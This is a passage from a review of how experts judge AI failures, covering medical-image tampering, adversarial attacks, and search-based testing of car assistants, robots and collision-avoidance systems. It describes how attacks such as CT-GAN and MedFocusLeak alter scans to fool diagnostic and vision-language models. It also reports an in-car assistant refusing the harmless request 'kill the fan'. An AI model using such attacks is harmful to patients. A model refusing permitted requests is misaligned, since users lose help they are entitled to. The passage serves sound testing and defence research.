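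Neither experience nor viewing time explains which readers did well. Reader 4 had the second-least experience and spent about seven seconds on each image in Session 3, while Reader 5 spent almost nineteen.

### Is the model wrong?

If someone adds a convincing tumour to a mammogram, a model that reports cancer has arguably read the image correctly. The error happened earlier, when someone changed the image between the scanner and the model. In legal terms, this is a failure in the chain of custody, the record of who has handled a piece of evidence. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes misinterpreting a genuine image from manipulating the diagnostic evidence.

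As with the erased edge of the collapsed lung, the model is wrong only if "the correct answer" means the patient's actual condition. By that standard, any radiologist who trusts the image is wrong too. Retraining the model to keep its original answer on the altered image would only teach it to overlook real tumours.

All this assumes that the altered tissue looks cancerous or healthy to a radiologist, which Zhou and colleagues didn't test. They did test the diagnostic network, which separated images with inserted cancer from images with cancer removed more accurately (AUROC 0.94) than it separated real cancers from real negatives (0.82). The GANs may have drawn unusually clear examples of cancerous and healthy tissue. But the part of each GAN that scored its output had almost the same design as the diagnostic network, so the GANs may instead have exaggerated features that such networks respond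 to and radiologists don't.

In an earlier study, *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) cut a small cube out of a three-dimensional lung scan, had a GAN fill it with either cancerous or healthy tissue, and pasted it back. Three radiologists with 2 to 7 years' experience each diagnosed 80 complete scans without knowing that 60 were altered. They diagnosed cancer in 99 percent of the cases where the GAN had inserted it, and judged that about a third of the inserted cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. Where the GAN had removed cancer, they called 94 percent healthy, although the paper's count by patient comes to 90 percent. Only one radiologist reported anything abnormal about the scans themselves, which was some noise where the GAN had removed a nodule.

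A cancer-screening model that had won a million-dollar competition made the same errors as the specialists on nearly all the altered scans, so it is hard to blame those errors on the model.

Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60 percent of the patients with inserted cancer and 87 percent of those with cancer removed. Removal may be harder to spot because it leaves no nodule to examine, so a suspicious reader has to check the whole lung. The percentages are rough because only five scans had each type of alteration.

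### When the picture contradicts the answer

Zhou and colleagues argue that experts may catch an attack that adds invisible noise more easily than one that redraws the tissue. The noise changes the model's answer but not what the radiologist sees, so if the model classifies a breast as healthy and the radiologist can see a tumour, something is obviously wrong. If the attacker has also removed the tumour from the image, the model's answer matches what the radiologist sees.

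This protection works only if a person looks at the image. In the hospital described earlier, where films that the model labels "normal" wait until the next day, nobody sees the contradiction until after the delay. If nobody ever reads those films, nobody sees it. A doctor who reads the model's written report without opening the scan misses it too. Even a radiologist who notices the contradiction has not necessarily detected an attack, since models also make mistakes on unaltered images.

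They make a similar argument about swapping in a completely different image. A radiologist normally has the patient's earlier scans and notes, which may not match the new image. The readers in their study had neither, so they may have caught fewer fakes than they would at work. But the readers were also looking for fakes, which radiologists do not normally do.

*When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of the first kind on vision-language models. The attack alters only patches of background outside the area needed for the diagnosis, by at most 16/255 per pixel, to make the model produce a plausible but wrong report. In one example, the model's report described a possible brain tumour before the attack and a normal scan after it. Anyone who looked at the altered scan could still see what the first report described.

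Three medical interns, supervised by a senior medical expert, rated this attack and two older ones on 30 images for each type of scan. They scored how harmful the model's report was, from 1 (still correct and safe) to 5 (likely to cause a serious diagnostic error). They also scored the image from 1 (too damaged for diagnosis) to 5 (indistinguishable from the original), and then gave the attack an overall score.

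| Attack | Clinical harm | Image quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedFocusLeak (the new attack) | 3.94 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| M-Attack | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| FOA-Attack | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

The interns' ratings don't support the paper's claim that the new attack is imperceptible and stealthy enough to deceive human experts. The attack averaged 3.5 on a scale where 3 means that the changes are noticeable but the image is still readable, so the average is closer to "noticeable" than to "indistinguishable". The interns also knew that they were rating attacks, and the test included no untouched images to show how often they would suspect those too, so $d'$ can't be calculated from the ratings. The interns agreed closely with one another (Cohen's kappa = 0.82), but they were trainees, and specialists might have noticed more.

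The harm scores are more informative. The interns rated the new attack's reports, on average, as well beyond "mildly misleading", the middle of the scale. But they were judging the text, not what a doctor who also had the scan would do with it.

### Newer fakes

Image generators have improved a great deal since 2021, and faking a medical image no longer requires training a GAN. *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes editing tools that can add or remove lesions in real scans from a written instruction. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two general-purpose image generators, gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview. Each produced 320 diseased chest X-rays from text alone and another 320 from the same text plus a real, normal X-ray. Four board-certified radiologists with 4 to 20 years'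 experience judged all 1,280 generated X-rays, mixed with 320 real ones showing the same diseases.

The radiologists caught 45 percent of the synthetic films and accepted 92 percent of the real ones, a pooled $d'$ of about 1.3. They caught 56 percent of the films made from text alone ($d'$ about 1.6) but only 34 percent of those that started from a real film ($d'$ about 1.0). These two rates can be compared directly because the same readers judged both kinds in the same shuffled set, so the false alarms on real films are the same for both. A generator that starts from a real film can keep its anatomy and grain, so only the disease has to be added. This method is also the closer of the two to tampering with a patient's scan.

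FID ranked the four sets of synthetic films in the same order as the radiologists did. In the crowd study by Fazlija and colleagues, a similar measure ranked the most obvious attack as the best. Unequal set sizes are one likely cause of that failure, and the sets here were all the same size. Still, four sets are too few to show that FID is reliable.

Individual radiologists differed widely. Of the 320 films that gpt-image-2 had made from a real one, the least experienced radiologist caught 15, while another caught 146. In a second test, each radiologist saw the films they had missed, paired with real diseased films, and had to say which film in each pair was synthetic. Because they had to choose one, their threshold for calling a film fake no longer affected the result. They chose correctly 79 percent of the time for gpt-image-2 and 84 percent for the Gemini model, where guessing would give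 50 percent. The least experienced radiologist got 61 percent right on the gpt-image-2 films, so their poor score in the first test came partly from rarely calling anything fake.

Clinicians seldom have a matching real film for comparison, and they see far fewer fakes than readers saw in the main test, where 80 percent of the films were synthetic. If 100 of a hospital's 100,000 films were fake, radiologists performing at the rates in this study would catch 45 of them and wrongly flag about 7,600 real films. With that many false alarms, they would soon stop reporting suspicious films. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the synthetic films showed the disease they were supposed to, so, as with the mammograms, readers might accept a film as real without accepting the intended diagnosis.

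In a study led by the radiologist Mickael Tordjman, 17 radiologists from six countries first diagnosed 154 X-rays and rated their quality without knowing that ChatGPT had generated half of them. The study is described in *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Seven of the 17 noticed that some images were artificial, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. Once all the radiologists knew, they classified 75 percent of the images correctly on average, with individual scores from 58 to 92 percent, and years of experience made no measurable difference.

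The erased lesions described in the previous section suggest that small edits are harder to spot than whole synthetic films. Gurram and colleagues also asked their two specialists whether each image looked edited, after telling them that the study involved edited images. The radiologist separated edited from unedited images with an AUROC of 0.64, and the gastroenterologist with 0.68, which correspond to $d'$ values of about 0.5 and 0.7. The radiologist did no better than chance (0.53) at telling an erased lesion from a harmless edit elsewhere in the image. The specialists were probably detecting traces of the editing tool, which had little to do with the missing lesion.

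### Checking the file instead of the picture

Software may be better than people at spotting fakes. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports a detector that outperformed human experts on several types of scan. The study used images from twelve generators, and such a detector may do worse on images from other generators, as the validators trained on crowd workers' answers did.

A more direct solution is to check whether anyone has changed the file. Both RSNA and Wang and colleagues recommend digital signatures for this. When the scanner takes an image, it computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The viewing software later computes the fingerprint again and uses a matching public key to check it against the signature. The check fails if even one pixel has changed, so it catches faint noise as easily as an added tumour, and nobody has to spot the change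 by eye.

A signature can reveal only changes made after the scanner signs the image, so it doesn't help if an attacker controls the scanner or has its key. Ordinary processing, such as cropping or compression, also changes the file, so every program that legitimately edits an image has to sign its own version. Hospitals may be slow to adopt such a system. Mirsky and colleagues intercepted and altered scans on a working hospital's network, and found that hospitals often don't encrypt their internal imaging traffic, partly because their older equipment can't.

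## How do engineers judge the failures that automated search finds in vehicles and robots?

When a vehicle or robot fails a test, engineers have a situation, such as a narrow corridor or a spoken request, and the system's wrong response to it. They rarely have an untouched original to compare the failing input with. Failures include misclassified images, robots that stop halfway to their goal, and car voice assistants that switch off the wrong light. Engineers find such failures with search-based testing, in which software keeps altering test scenarios and builds on the ones that bring the system closest to failing.

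### How the search works

Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, tested a BMW in-car assistant that recommends places such as restaurants and hospitals. They describe each test as a list of features $x$. A fitness function $F(x)$ scores the assistant's answer, and a pass-or-fail rule, which testers call the oracle, decides from the score whether the test found a failure. The search runs as follows:

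1. The software draws 20 random combinations of features, such as an Italian restaurant, rated at least 4, requested politely, with one word missing. These 20 tests are the population.
2. A language model turns each combination into a sentence, and the assistant answers it.
3. The fitness function scores each answer from 0 to 1, once for how well the recommended place fits the request and once for the quality of the reply.
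4. The software favours the tests with the lowest scores. It swaps features between pairs of them (crossover) and changes a few features at random (mutation) to make new tests.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for three hours. Every test that scored below 0.75 on either measure counts as a failure.

The features allow more than 11 million combinations, so trying them all is impossible. A test may move any distance from its starting point. The fitness function measures how badly the system behaves, whereas the distance measures described earlier compare two inputs.

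Someone has to decide what "badly" means. For the quality of the reply, the score is

$$f_1 = 0.55R + 0.30D + 0.15P ,$$

where $R$ is relevance, $D$ is directness and $P$ is whether the reply offers a next step. The weights came from ratings by ten BMW participants. A fully relevant reply that offers a next step but rambles scores 0.70, which is a failure. Some of the failures this search finds are therefore annoying answers rather than wrong ones.

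### Obstacles for a walking robot

In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025) adapted Surrealist, a search tool built for drones, to test ANYmal, a four-legged robot that inspects industrial sites. An engineer first designs a simple scene by hand, such as a ten-metre walk between two boxes. The software then moves, resizes and rotates the obstacles and runs each version in a simulator. The search tries to reduce the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle, which is its fitness function.

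In a pilot, the search produced 429 tests aimed at one experimental navigation algorithm, which completed 40.3 percent of them. The algorithm had trouble with gaps narrower than 1.5 metres. Sometimes the robot went too close to an obstacle, and its collision protection stopped it. At other times it did not enter a gap that was wide enough, and ran out of time looking for a way around.

A newer algorithm completed 71.2 percent of the same tests. That comparison favours the newer algorithm, because the search had tailored the tests to the older one's weaknesses. But the newer algorithm also completed 68.3 percent of 422 tests tailored to its own weaknesses, so most of its advantage seems real.

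ANYbotics, the company that makes the robot, then used the tool for six months. Its results are confidential, so the published evidence is a survey of eight of its engineers, who watched a 14-minute video about the project and filled in a questionnaire. Three had used the tool, and the other five knew it from presentations and discussions. They rated the generated tests as a whole, not individual failures.

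The engineers gave the tests an average of 4.3 on a five-point scale for realism and relevance, and 3.6 for difficulty. The paper's summary lists realism as 4.5, but that figure comes from a different question, about how little the gap between simulation and reality worried them. All eight engineers called the tool effective or very effective at finding previously unknown failures. Five of them hadn't used it, so their answers must rest mostly on what colleagues had shown them.

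The engineers' main complaint was that the simulated environments were too simple. One wrote that industrial obstacles are "rarely as uniform as the cubes or cylinders used in testing". Others noted the lack of sensor noise and moving objects. The high realism score still makes sense because the navigation software uses a simplified map, on which the width of a gap matters more than an obstacle's appearance. The engineers found scenes with narrowing gaps especially realistic. The same cubes would be a poor test of whether the robot's cameras can recognise a pipe.

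### A tester reviews the in-car assistant's failures

Failures of BMW's navigation assistant are harder to classify than collisions. Sorokin and colleagues grouped the failures by the similarity of the assistant's answers, inspected 100 from each group, and identified nine types. They interviewed a specialist with seven years' experience testing such systems, who agreed that all nine could occur in the product and said which ones earlier testing had already found.

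The last column shows how many failures of each type STELLAR's guided search found. Two simpler methods, random testing and systematic combination of features, found the rest.

| Failure type | Seen in earlier testing? | Severity | Found by STELLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to the assistant's software fails | yes | high | 91% |
| Existing place not found | yes | high | 84% |
| Purpose of the request misunderstood | yes | high | 64% |
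| Wrong language detected | in another form | high | 86% |
| Technical text shown to the driver | no | high | 60% |
| Wrong rating given for a place | yes | medium | 79% |
| Empty answer | yes | medium | 57% |
| Name of a place misinterpreted | no | medium | 83% |
| Search not carried out | yes | low | 48% |

Two types of failure were new to the specialist. In one, the assistant treated a garbled word as part of a place name and reported that it could not find "ae supermarket". In the other, the assistant told the driver to apply a filter called "payment:card", an instruction meant for the software.

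The search triggered the language mix-up with "Schau me please a bar", which got a reply in German. The specialist had seen the mix-up before, but only when a native English speaker pronounced German street names as if they were English. That experience connects a sentence that looks contrived on its own to something real drivers do.

The study's claim that STELLAR is especially good at uncovering the two new types is fair for misinterpreted names, but less so for technical messages. The simpler methods found 40 percent of those, one of their best results in the table. Sending the assistant thousands of unusual requests might have been enough to reveal that fault, even without a fitness function.

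### Realistic types, doubtful examples

A follow-up, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, September 2026), covered a BMW assistant that operates lights, windows and heating. A BMW expert reviewed 20 tests from each group of similar failures. This expert also had seven years' experience and may be the same person as in the earlier study. The expert called every failure type realistic and had the researchers merge related groups, which left six types.

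The assistant's most common failure was carrying out only part of a request. It also tended to leave lights off when a request didn't specify "on" or "off", asked needless questions, changed settings nobody had mentioned, and confirmed changes it had not made. Occasionally it refused a harmless request. When one driver asked it to "kill the fan", it replied that it could not answer, probably because "kill" set off a safety filter.

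A realistic type of failure can still include tests where the assistant did nothing wrong. The search deletes words to imitate speech recognition mistakes, which can change a sentence's meaning. In the example of a needless question, the request was "drop the temperature 25 degrees", and the assistant asked whether to set the cabin to 25°C. Without the word "to", the request could mean lowering the temperature by 25 degrees, so checking seems sensible.

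The example for the missing "on" or "off" has the same problem. The request was to "turn the headlights", and the expected result, headlights on, came from the test's specification, not the sentence. The image generators that Riccio and Tonella tested also had this problem. Reviewing 20 tests per group should catch some of these cases, but the interview was about whether the types were realistic, which is easier to judge than whether each expected answer was right.

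The expert's approval doesn't show that guided search was necessary either. With GPT-5, the language model used for this review, the two new versions of the search found about 29 and 31 failures per run, while random testing found about 32.

### Rebuilding the scene in a real car

In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin and Friedl (2026) physically rebuilt some of their test scenes rather than relying on opinion. They tested a BMW prototype that takes a camera image of a car's interior and answers questions such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. The search varied a three-dimensional model of the cabin, including the driver's build, the lighting, and the position of phones, luggage and a baby seat. Because software had built each scene, the researchers had the right answers.

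The fitness function added up the correct answers, weighted by importance. The score fell by 0.10 for an error about the seat belt or a baby, and by 0.05 for an error about a cola can. The prototype made at least one error in about 62 percent of the scenes from the guided search, compared with 30 percent of random scenes.

The researchers then picked 53 scenes at random, from both passed and failed tests, and recreated them in a car. Three people of suitable height and weight played the driver, and a doll played the baby. The work took up to six hours. Three other people confirmed that every photograph showed the same scene as its computer-generated version. The prototype answered the questions three times for each image, and the researchers used the most common answers. On 89 percent of the features, the prototype was either right on both the photograph and the computer-generated image or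 wrong on both.

The paper concludes that failures found in simulation largely carry over to the real world, but the 89 percent agreement rate doesn't establish that. There were 12 features in each of the 53 scenes, so about 636 comparisons in total. Suppose the prototype had made one error on each of the 53 computer-generated images, none of those errors had recurred on the photographs, and everything else had matched. The agreement rate would have been 583 out of 636, or 92 percent, even though no failures carried over. The study doesn't report the share of errors on the generated images that recurred on the photographs, which would settle the question.

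The rebuilt scenes are more useful for showing where the simulation goes wrong. The two kinds of image led to different results on only 2 percent of the driver-related features, such as emotion and holding a phone. Luggage behind the front seats and a black seat belt on a black shirt caused more problems, as the belt can disappear into the shirt in the simulation. Missing a seat belt is a serious error, but in this case the rendering may have caused it.

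The prototype itself may also cause some of the disagreement, because it was only a little over 90 percent consistent when given the same image repeatedly. Taking the most common of three answers reduces this variation but doesn't remove it.

Copying the colours and blur of a real photograph onto the simulated scene made the images look more like photographs and raised agreement slightly, by 2.6 percent. The researchers also tried newer AI image editors, which are meant to add more photographic detail, but these moved the driver's arms or shifted the camera, so the known answers might no longer apply.

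### Asking an expert or rebuilding the scene?

An expert can connect a failure to the history of a product, as the BMW specialist did with the mispronounced street names, and can judge how serious it is. One interview covered nine types of failure with very little effort. However, the expert can't establish whether the failure would recur with a real camera or microphone.

Experts may also answer a slightly different question from the one researchers need answered. Sorokin and Friedl asked a BMW expert with more than 20 years' experience how realistic their scenes were. The expert replied that they were more realistic than existing synthetic scenes, which does not establish how they compare with a real car. The vanishing seat belt was noticed only when the researchers rebuilt the scenes.

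The typical error in an interview is to accept any failure that sounds plausible. The BMW experts accepted all nine types in the first study and every type in the second, and neither study slipped in an invented failure to see whether they would reject it. (How much weight one person's review can bear is a question for a later section.)

Rebuilding a scene tests the actual equipment, but it is much more work. The 53 car interiors took less than seven minutes each, but they were easy because the car was parked and nobody was in danger. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies that work on self-driving cars. Some said they move tests into simulation where they can because physical tests are expensive, slow and potentially dangerous. They keep physical tests for things a simulator represents badly, such as sensor behaviour and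 hardware delays.

Reproducing a failure in a physical test proves that it can happen, but not that it ever will outside the test, because the researchers put the suitcase there themselves. A failure may also be real even if the test doesn't reproduce it. One tester in the interviews described critical failures that appear only occasionally and are hard to reproduce even under identical conditions.

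Using both simulation and physical tests is sensible, and ANYbotics more or less does so. Its engineers use simulation to look for weaknesses and then try new software on real robots. Of those surveyed, 71 percent found the generated tests very valuable for deciding which physical tests to run first. One engineer would not release a new navigation algorithm without testing it in Surrealist, while another would still repeat the tests in the real world.

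### What engineers look for in a failure

Engineers reject some machine-found failures. One of nine practitioners interviewed by Song and colleagues warned that optimised or AI-generated scenarios can stop resembling real driving, and none of the nine knew of an established way to decide when a scenario is realistic enough. For *From Research to Practice* (2026), Song, Nouri and colleagues presented 17 testing papers to 21 practitioners at Volvo Cars, whose reactions give a better idea of which failures engineers reject.

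Two of those papers used adversarial perturbations. One added a faint pattern to every frame of a driving video to make the car steer and accelerate wrongly. The practitioners doubted that a real camera would ever record such a pattern. The other put a printed patch, a far more visible change, on a pedestrian's T-shirt. The practitioners considered the patch highly relevant because they had seen clothing colours make their own systems miss pedestrians who blended into the background. They judged the two perturbations differently because only the patch matched failures they already knew, and the distance between two images cannot measure such a match.

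Field failures also show whether a simulator can be trusted. ANYbotics' engineers noticed two new kinds of failure during field tests, and one of the researchers built simulated tests to reproduce them. The engineers rated this approach 4.1 out of 5 for relevance and 4.4 for checking whether a repair had worked, but only 3.3 for finding the underlying cause. Three of the eight engineers rated the effort of turning a real failure into a starting scene as high. One engineer said the team came to trust the tool because it produced problems that they later saw on real robots.

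Engineers want to recognise the cause of a failure because they have to decide what to change. An engineer who learns that the word "kill" sets off the safety filter, for example, knows where to start. By contrast, the Volvo practitioners found some scenarios hard to interpret when the search was designed only to make the car break a requirement, such as a speed limit. They wanted extra constraints to keep the situations plausible.

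Novelty matters because another example of a known fault teaches a team very little. The September 2026 search from BMW tries to find new faults by rewarding tests that differ from the failures already found. On the navigation assistant running GPT-5, one version found an average of 142 failures per run, compared with 191 for the original STELLAR. But in equally large samples from both, the new version's failures covered all the groups of similar failures, while STELLAR's covered 94 percent. This measure of novelty is also a distance measure. It captures how much a test differs from earlier tests but not whether the engineers already know about the fault, so the researchers had to ask them.

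Finally, a failure is more useful if someone can fix it. The Volvo practitioners highly valued a method that uses braking distances and acceleration to calculate the hardest situation a car could still handle safely. A crash in that situation points to something the software should have done better, unlike a crash that no driver could have avoided. All eight ANYbotics engineers said Surrealist would be good for regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after each change to the software.

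How hard a failure is to fix can affect how serious it appears. The BMW specialist rated only one of the nine failure types as low severity, the one in which the assistant repeats the request but never carries out the search. The specialist's reason was that the fault probably comes from synchronisation problems within the system and is difficult to avoid. That is a reason to delay the repair, but it doesn't change the effect on the driver, who still gets no answer.

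## How often would the failing input arise by chance?

BMW's specialists agreed that the failures found by the search could occur, but drivers might encounter such a failure every day or only once in the lifetime of the fleet. To estimate how often, testers need the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs in actual use. It covers failures that arise by accident, but not those caused by an attacker.

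### From a list of failures to an error rate

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, use the profile to estimate the probability $\lambda$ that a classifier gets its next input wrong. They divide the space of possible inputs into $m$ small cells and add up

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i \, \lambda_i ,$$

where $Op_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the probability that the model errs on an input from that cell. A list of failing inputs supplies neither number. It shows only that $\lambda_i$ is above zero in some cells.

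Suppose a hospital takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year. A search finds hundreds of failing films among those from a detector with a rare electrical fault, but only a handful among slightly dark films of patients who have turned a few degrees.

| | Cell A: detector fault | Cell B: dark film, patient turned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a film falls in the cell | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Chance of an error within the cell | 40% | 2% |
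| Expected errors per year | 0.04 | 100 |

Repairing cell A completely would prevent one error every 25 years, while lowering the error rate in cell B from 2 to 1.5 percent would prevent 25 errors every year. Repairing one cell can also add errors in another. If retraining eliminated the errors in cell A but raised the error rate in cell B to 2.1 percent, the hospital would have about five more errors a year.

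The sum counts all errors equally, although misreading a red traffic light as green is worse than the reverse. Zhao and colleagues say their method can count different types of error separately.

They demonstrated the method on a toy problem from Siemens Mobility, in which a model classifies points in a square. They divided the square into 62,500 cells, each slightly smaller than the shortest distance between two points with different labels, so that each cell should have a single correct answer. To estimate $Op_i$, they used kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every recorded point and adds the curves together. To estimate $\lambda_i$, they drew random points from the cell and counted the model's errors. They combined the uncertainty in all these estimates into an upper limit on $\lambda$.

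Ordinary test accuracy gives a simpler estimate of the same quantity. If the test images resemble the images seen in actual use, a model with 95 percent accuracy has a $\lambda$ of about 5 percent.

### Searching where inputs are common

Two months earlier, Zhao and colleagues had introduced the idea of operational adversarial examples in a plan without experiments. Testers would learn the profile, choose starting images (seeds), search around each one for failures, retrain the model on them, and estimate its reliability, repeating these steps until the estimate was good enough. Tests drawn directly from the profile would represent actual use but find few failures, so they also proposed directing the search towards places where the model is fragile.

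Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, turned the idea into working software:

1. The encoder of a VAE compresses each training image into between 4 and 32 numbers. Kernel density estimation on those numbers shows how common similar images are.
2. The software predicts how fragile the model is around each candidate seed. It compares the model's output scores for the seed with its scores for images that have other labels, and a small gap suggests fragility. Searching around every candidate would be more accurate but would use up the testing budget.
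3. It multiplies the two values, after putting them on the same scale, and keeps the highest-ranking seeds.
4. An evolutionary search alters each seed within an $L_\infty$ limit. It first pushes the images towards a wrong answer. Once most of them fool the model, it also rewards naturalness.

The naturalness score in the main experiments was the mean squared difference between the altered image and its seed, which is the $L_2$ distance in another form. "Natural" therefore meant "close to the original", and no people judged the images.

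The $L_\infty$ limit is based on the shortest distance between differently labelled images in the dataset, much like the cell size in the toy problem. Setting the limit this way would be risky for X-rays, because films of two patients differ almost everywhere, and by far more than the change needed to erase a faint nodule.

The selected seeds came from regions 3.5 to 12 times as dense as those of random seeds, depending on the dataset. The table compares the full method with projected gradient descent, the ordinary search.

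| | PGD, random seeds | PGD, selected seeds | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits: seeds that led to a failure | 42% | 79% | 68% |
| Handwritten digits: FID (lower is closer) | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Handwritten digits: computing time | 0.04 s | 0.03 s | 204 s |
| House numbers: seeds that led to a failure | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| House numbers: FID (lower is closer) | 107 | 103 | 91 |
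| House numbers: computing time | 10 s | 10 s | 238 s |

Most of the operational benefit comes from the choice of seeds, and any search can use the same seeds. Starting from them, PGD found at least as many failures as the evolutionary search in far less time. The evolutionary search mainly kept the altered images closer to the originals.

But an altered copy of a common seed can still be rare. Huang and colleagues also estimated how often a random change within the limit would fool the model. The average logarithm of that probability was about −22 for the selected digits and −8 for the selected house numbers. If these are natural logarithms, they correspond to chances of about one in four billion and one in 4,000. Random changes will therefore almost never make a digit classifier fail in this way, even on its most ordinary inputs.

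Retraining the house-number classifier on 50,000 adversarial examples from the full method also lowered its accuracy on ordinary house numbers from 95 to 81 percent, and retraining on PGD's examples lowered it to 64 percent. On a new set of adversarial examples, the classifier got 91 percent right after retraining on the full method's examples, compared with 70 percent after retraining on PGD's. The new set used the same notion of naturalness as the full method, which favours that method.

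If the ordinary test images represent actual use, the repair raised $\lambda$ from about 5 to 19 percent, making the classifier much less reliable. The original model got every image in the new adversarial set wrong, so we calculate that the repair would reduce total errors only if adversarial examples of this kind made up at least 13.5 percent of all inputs. Retraining on only 500 examples lowered accuracy on ordinary images by one percentage point, and would reduce total errors if these adversarial examples made up more than about 2 percent of inputs.

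### The likeliest path to a near-collision

An aircraft collision develops over many seconds, so its probability depends on a sequence of events. Almost any system fails if conditions around it are bad enough, as when an oncoming car swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) therefore searches for the most probable sequence that ends in a failure.

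A simulator runs the system one step at a time. At step $t$, the search chooses a disturbance $x_t$, such as a pilot's turn, whose probability depends on the current situation $s_t$. The goal is

$$\max_{x_0, x_1, \dots} \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the last state being a failure.}$$

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the sequence with the highest sum is the most probable one. The search uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The reward for each step is the log-probability of its disturbance. A run that ends without a failure receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, such as how far apart the aircraft stayed. This penalty steers later attempts closer to a failure. The algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible choices and makes more attempts on the branches that have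 scored well.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision may be 20 to 40 seconds away. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. For encounters between two aircraft, Lee and colleagues took the probabilities of the pilots' manoeuvres from a statistical model of radar recordings. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

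The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. The encounters started from positions likely to lead to trouble and the search then made them more dangerous, so these figures are not accident rates. Random simulation with two aircraft found no near-collisions in the same computing time.

Most of the near-collisions needed several coincidences, such as two aircraft crossing in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded. In others, an aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards another as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues think such manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicts, because the simulator left out the earlier traffic alert that real pilots get. The designers could make ACAS X intervene sooner, but pilots would then get more unnecessary warnings.

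One three-aircraft failure was more useful. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. The system then told them all to follow the same climb rate, so they approached each other without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem, and both they and the TCAS developers were working on it. This sequence of events had a probability density of $5.8 \times 10^{-7}$. Another three-aircraft example, in which one aircraft had no room to escape, had a density of $10^{-16}$.

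These densities rank sequences by relative likelihood but do not give the probability of encountering them in operation. They also leave out how likely the starting positions and speeds were. The published example with the highest density, $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$, is an encounter in which one aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, a combination that Lee and colleagues consider very rare in operation. In another example, they could not tell how the aircraft would have reached their starting positions.

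To estimate how often failures occur, analysts have to sample encounters without steering them towards failure. In a separate set of 75 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near-collision was 4.4 in 10,000 with TCAS and 3.6 in 10,000 with ACAS X. ACAS X also did better in stress testing. Lee and colleagues ran both systems side by side from 2,700 starting situations and found 39 sequences in which only TCAS failed and 28 in which only ACAS X did. They reported their results to the developers, and the work contributed to the certification case for ACAS X, which the standards body RTCA accepted in 2018.

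### Thousands of failures, perhaps one fault

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to a commercial product in development that turns a list of waypoints into a detailed flight path. A turn counted as a failure if the length the software gave for it differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by its angle and radius.

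A domain expert set the probabilities for the waypoints, with an average distance of 50 nautical miles between consecutive waypoints. The wind probabilities came from weather data. Each method was then run 5,000 times.

| Method | Failures |
|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 |
| Cross-entropy method (another guided search) | 24 |
| Random sampling from the expert's distribution | 5 |
| Random sampling of routes from a navigation database | 0 |

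The 4,394 failures include variations of the same faults, because the search keeps returning to a failure it has found to look for more probable versions. Many of the failures involved two identical waypoints in a row, which Moss and colleagues call possible but unlikely. In one example, the waypoints were 486 feet apart and the predicted turn ran three nautical miles too far.

The database routes are the closest thing here to a real operational profile, and none of them came near triggering a failure. The published miss distance implies that the largest discrepancy on any of them was about two inches. The fault is real, but it seems to require a flight plan unlike the standard routes. A pilot or dispatcher might still enter one by mistake, and the expert's distribution can't show how often that would happen. Moss and colleagues gave the failures to the developers, who would need to run them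 through the whole flight management system to see whether they mattered. The paper reports no repairs.

### Probabilities that nobody has measured

Profiles are least reliable for rare inputs, and many of a mature system's failures occur on rare inputs. Suppose the hospital checks a year of records and finds no films with the detector fault. It can then be 95 percent confident only that the fault affects fewer than about 3 films in 100,000, which is 30 times the rate in the example. At that limit, cell A would cause 1.2 errors a year, still far fewer than cell B's 100. The hospital can therefore decide which cell to repair first, but it can't claim that the fault causes less than one error per million films.

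The toy problem had two dimensions, with 250 divisions along each. A small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so the same divisions would give $250^{784}$ cells, and most of them will have no data. Compressing the images reduces the number of dimensions, but the density between recorded images must then be extrapolated.

An empty cell also has no known correct answer. Zhao and colleagues run the model on random points in the cell and take its most common answer as correct, assuming the model does better than guessing there. If the model gives the same wrong answer for nearly every input in the cell, this procedure counts that answer as correct and gives the cell an error rate near zero.

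Existing datasets can also differ from the inputs a model receives in use. Developers often collect similar numbers of examples from each class so that the model learns them all, even if some classes are rare in practice. Huang and colleagues assume that future inputs will resemble the training data, and leave changes in the distribution to future work.

### Who decides what can vary?

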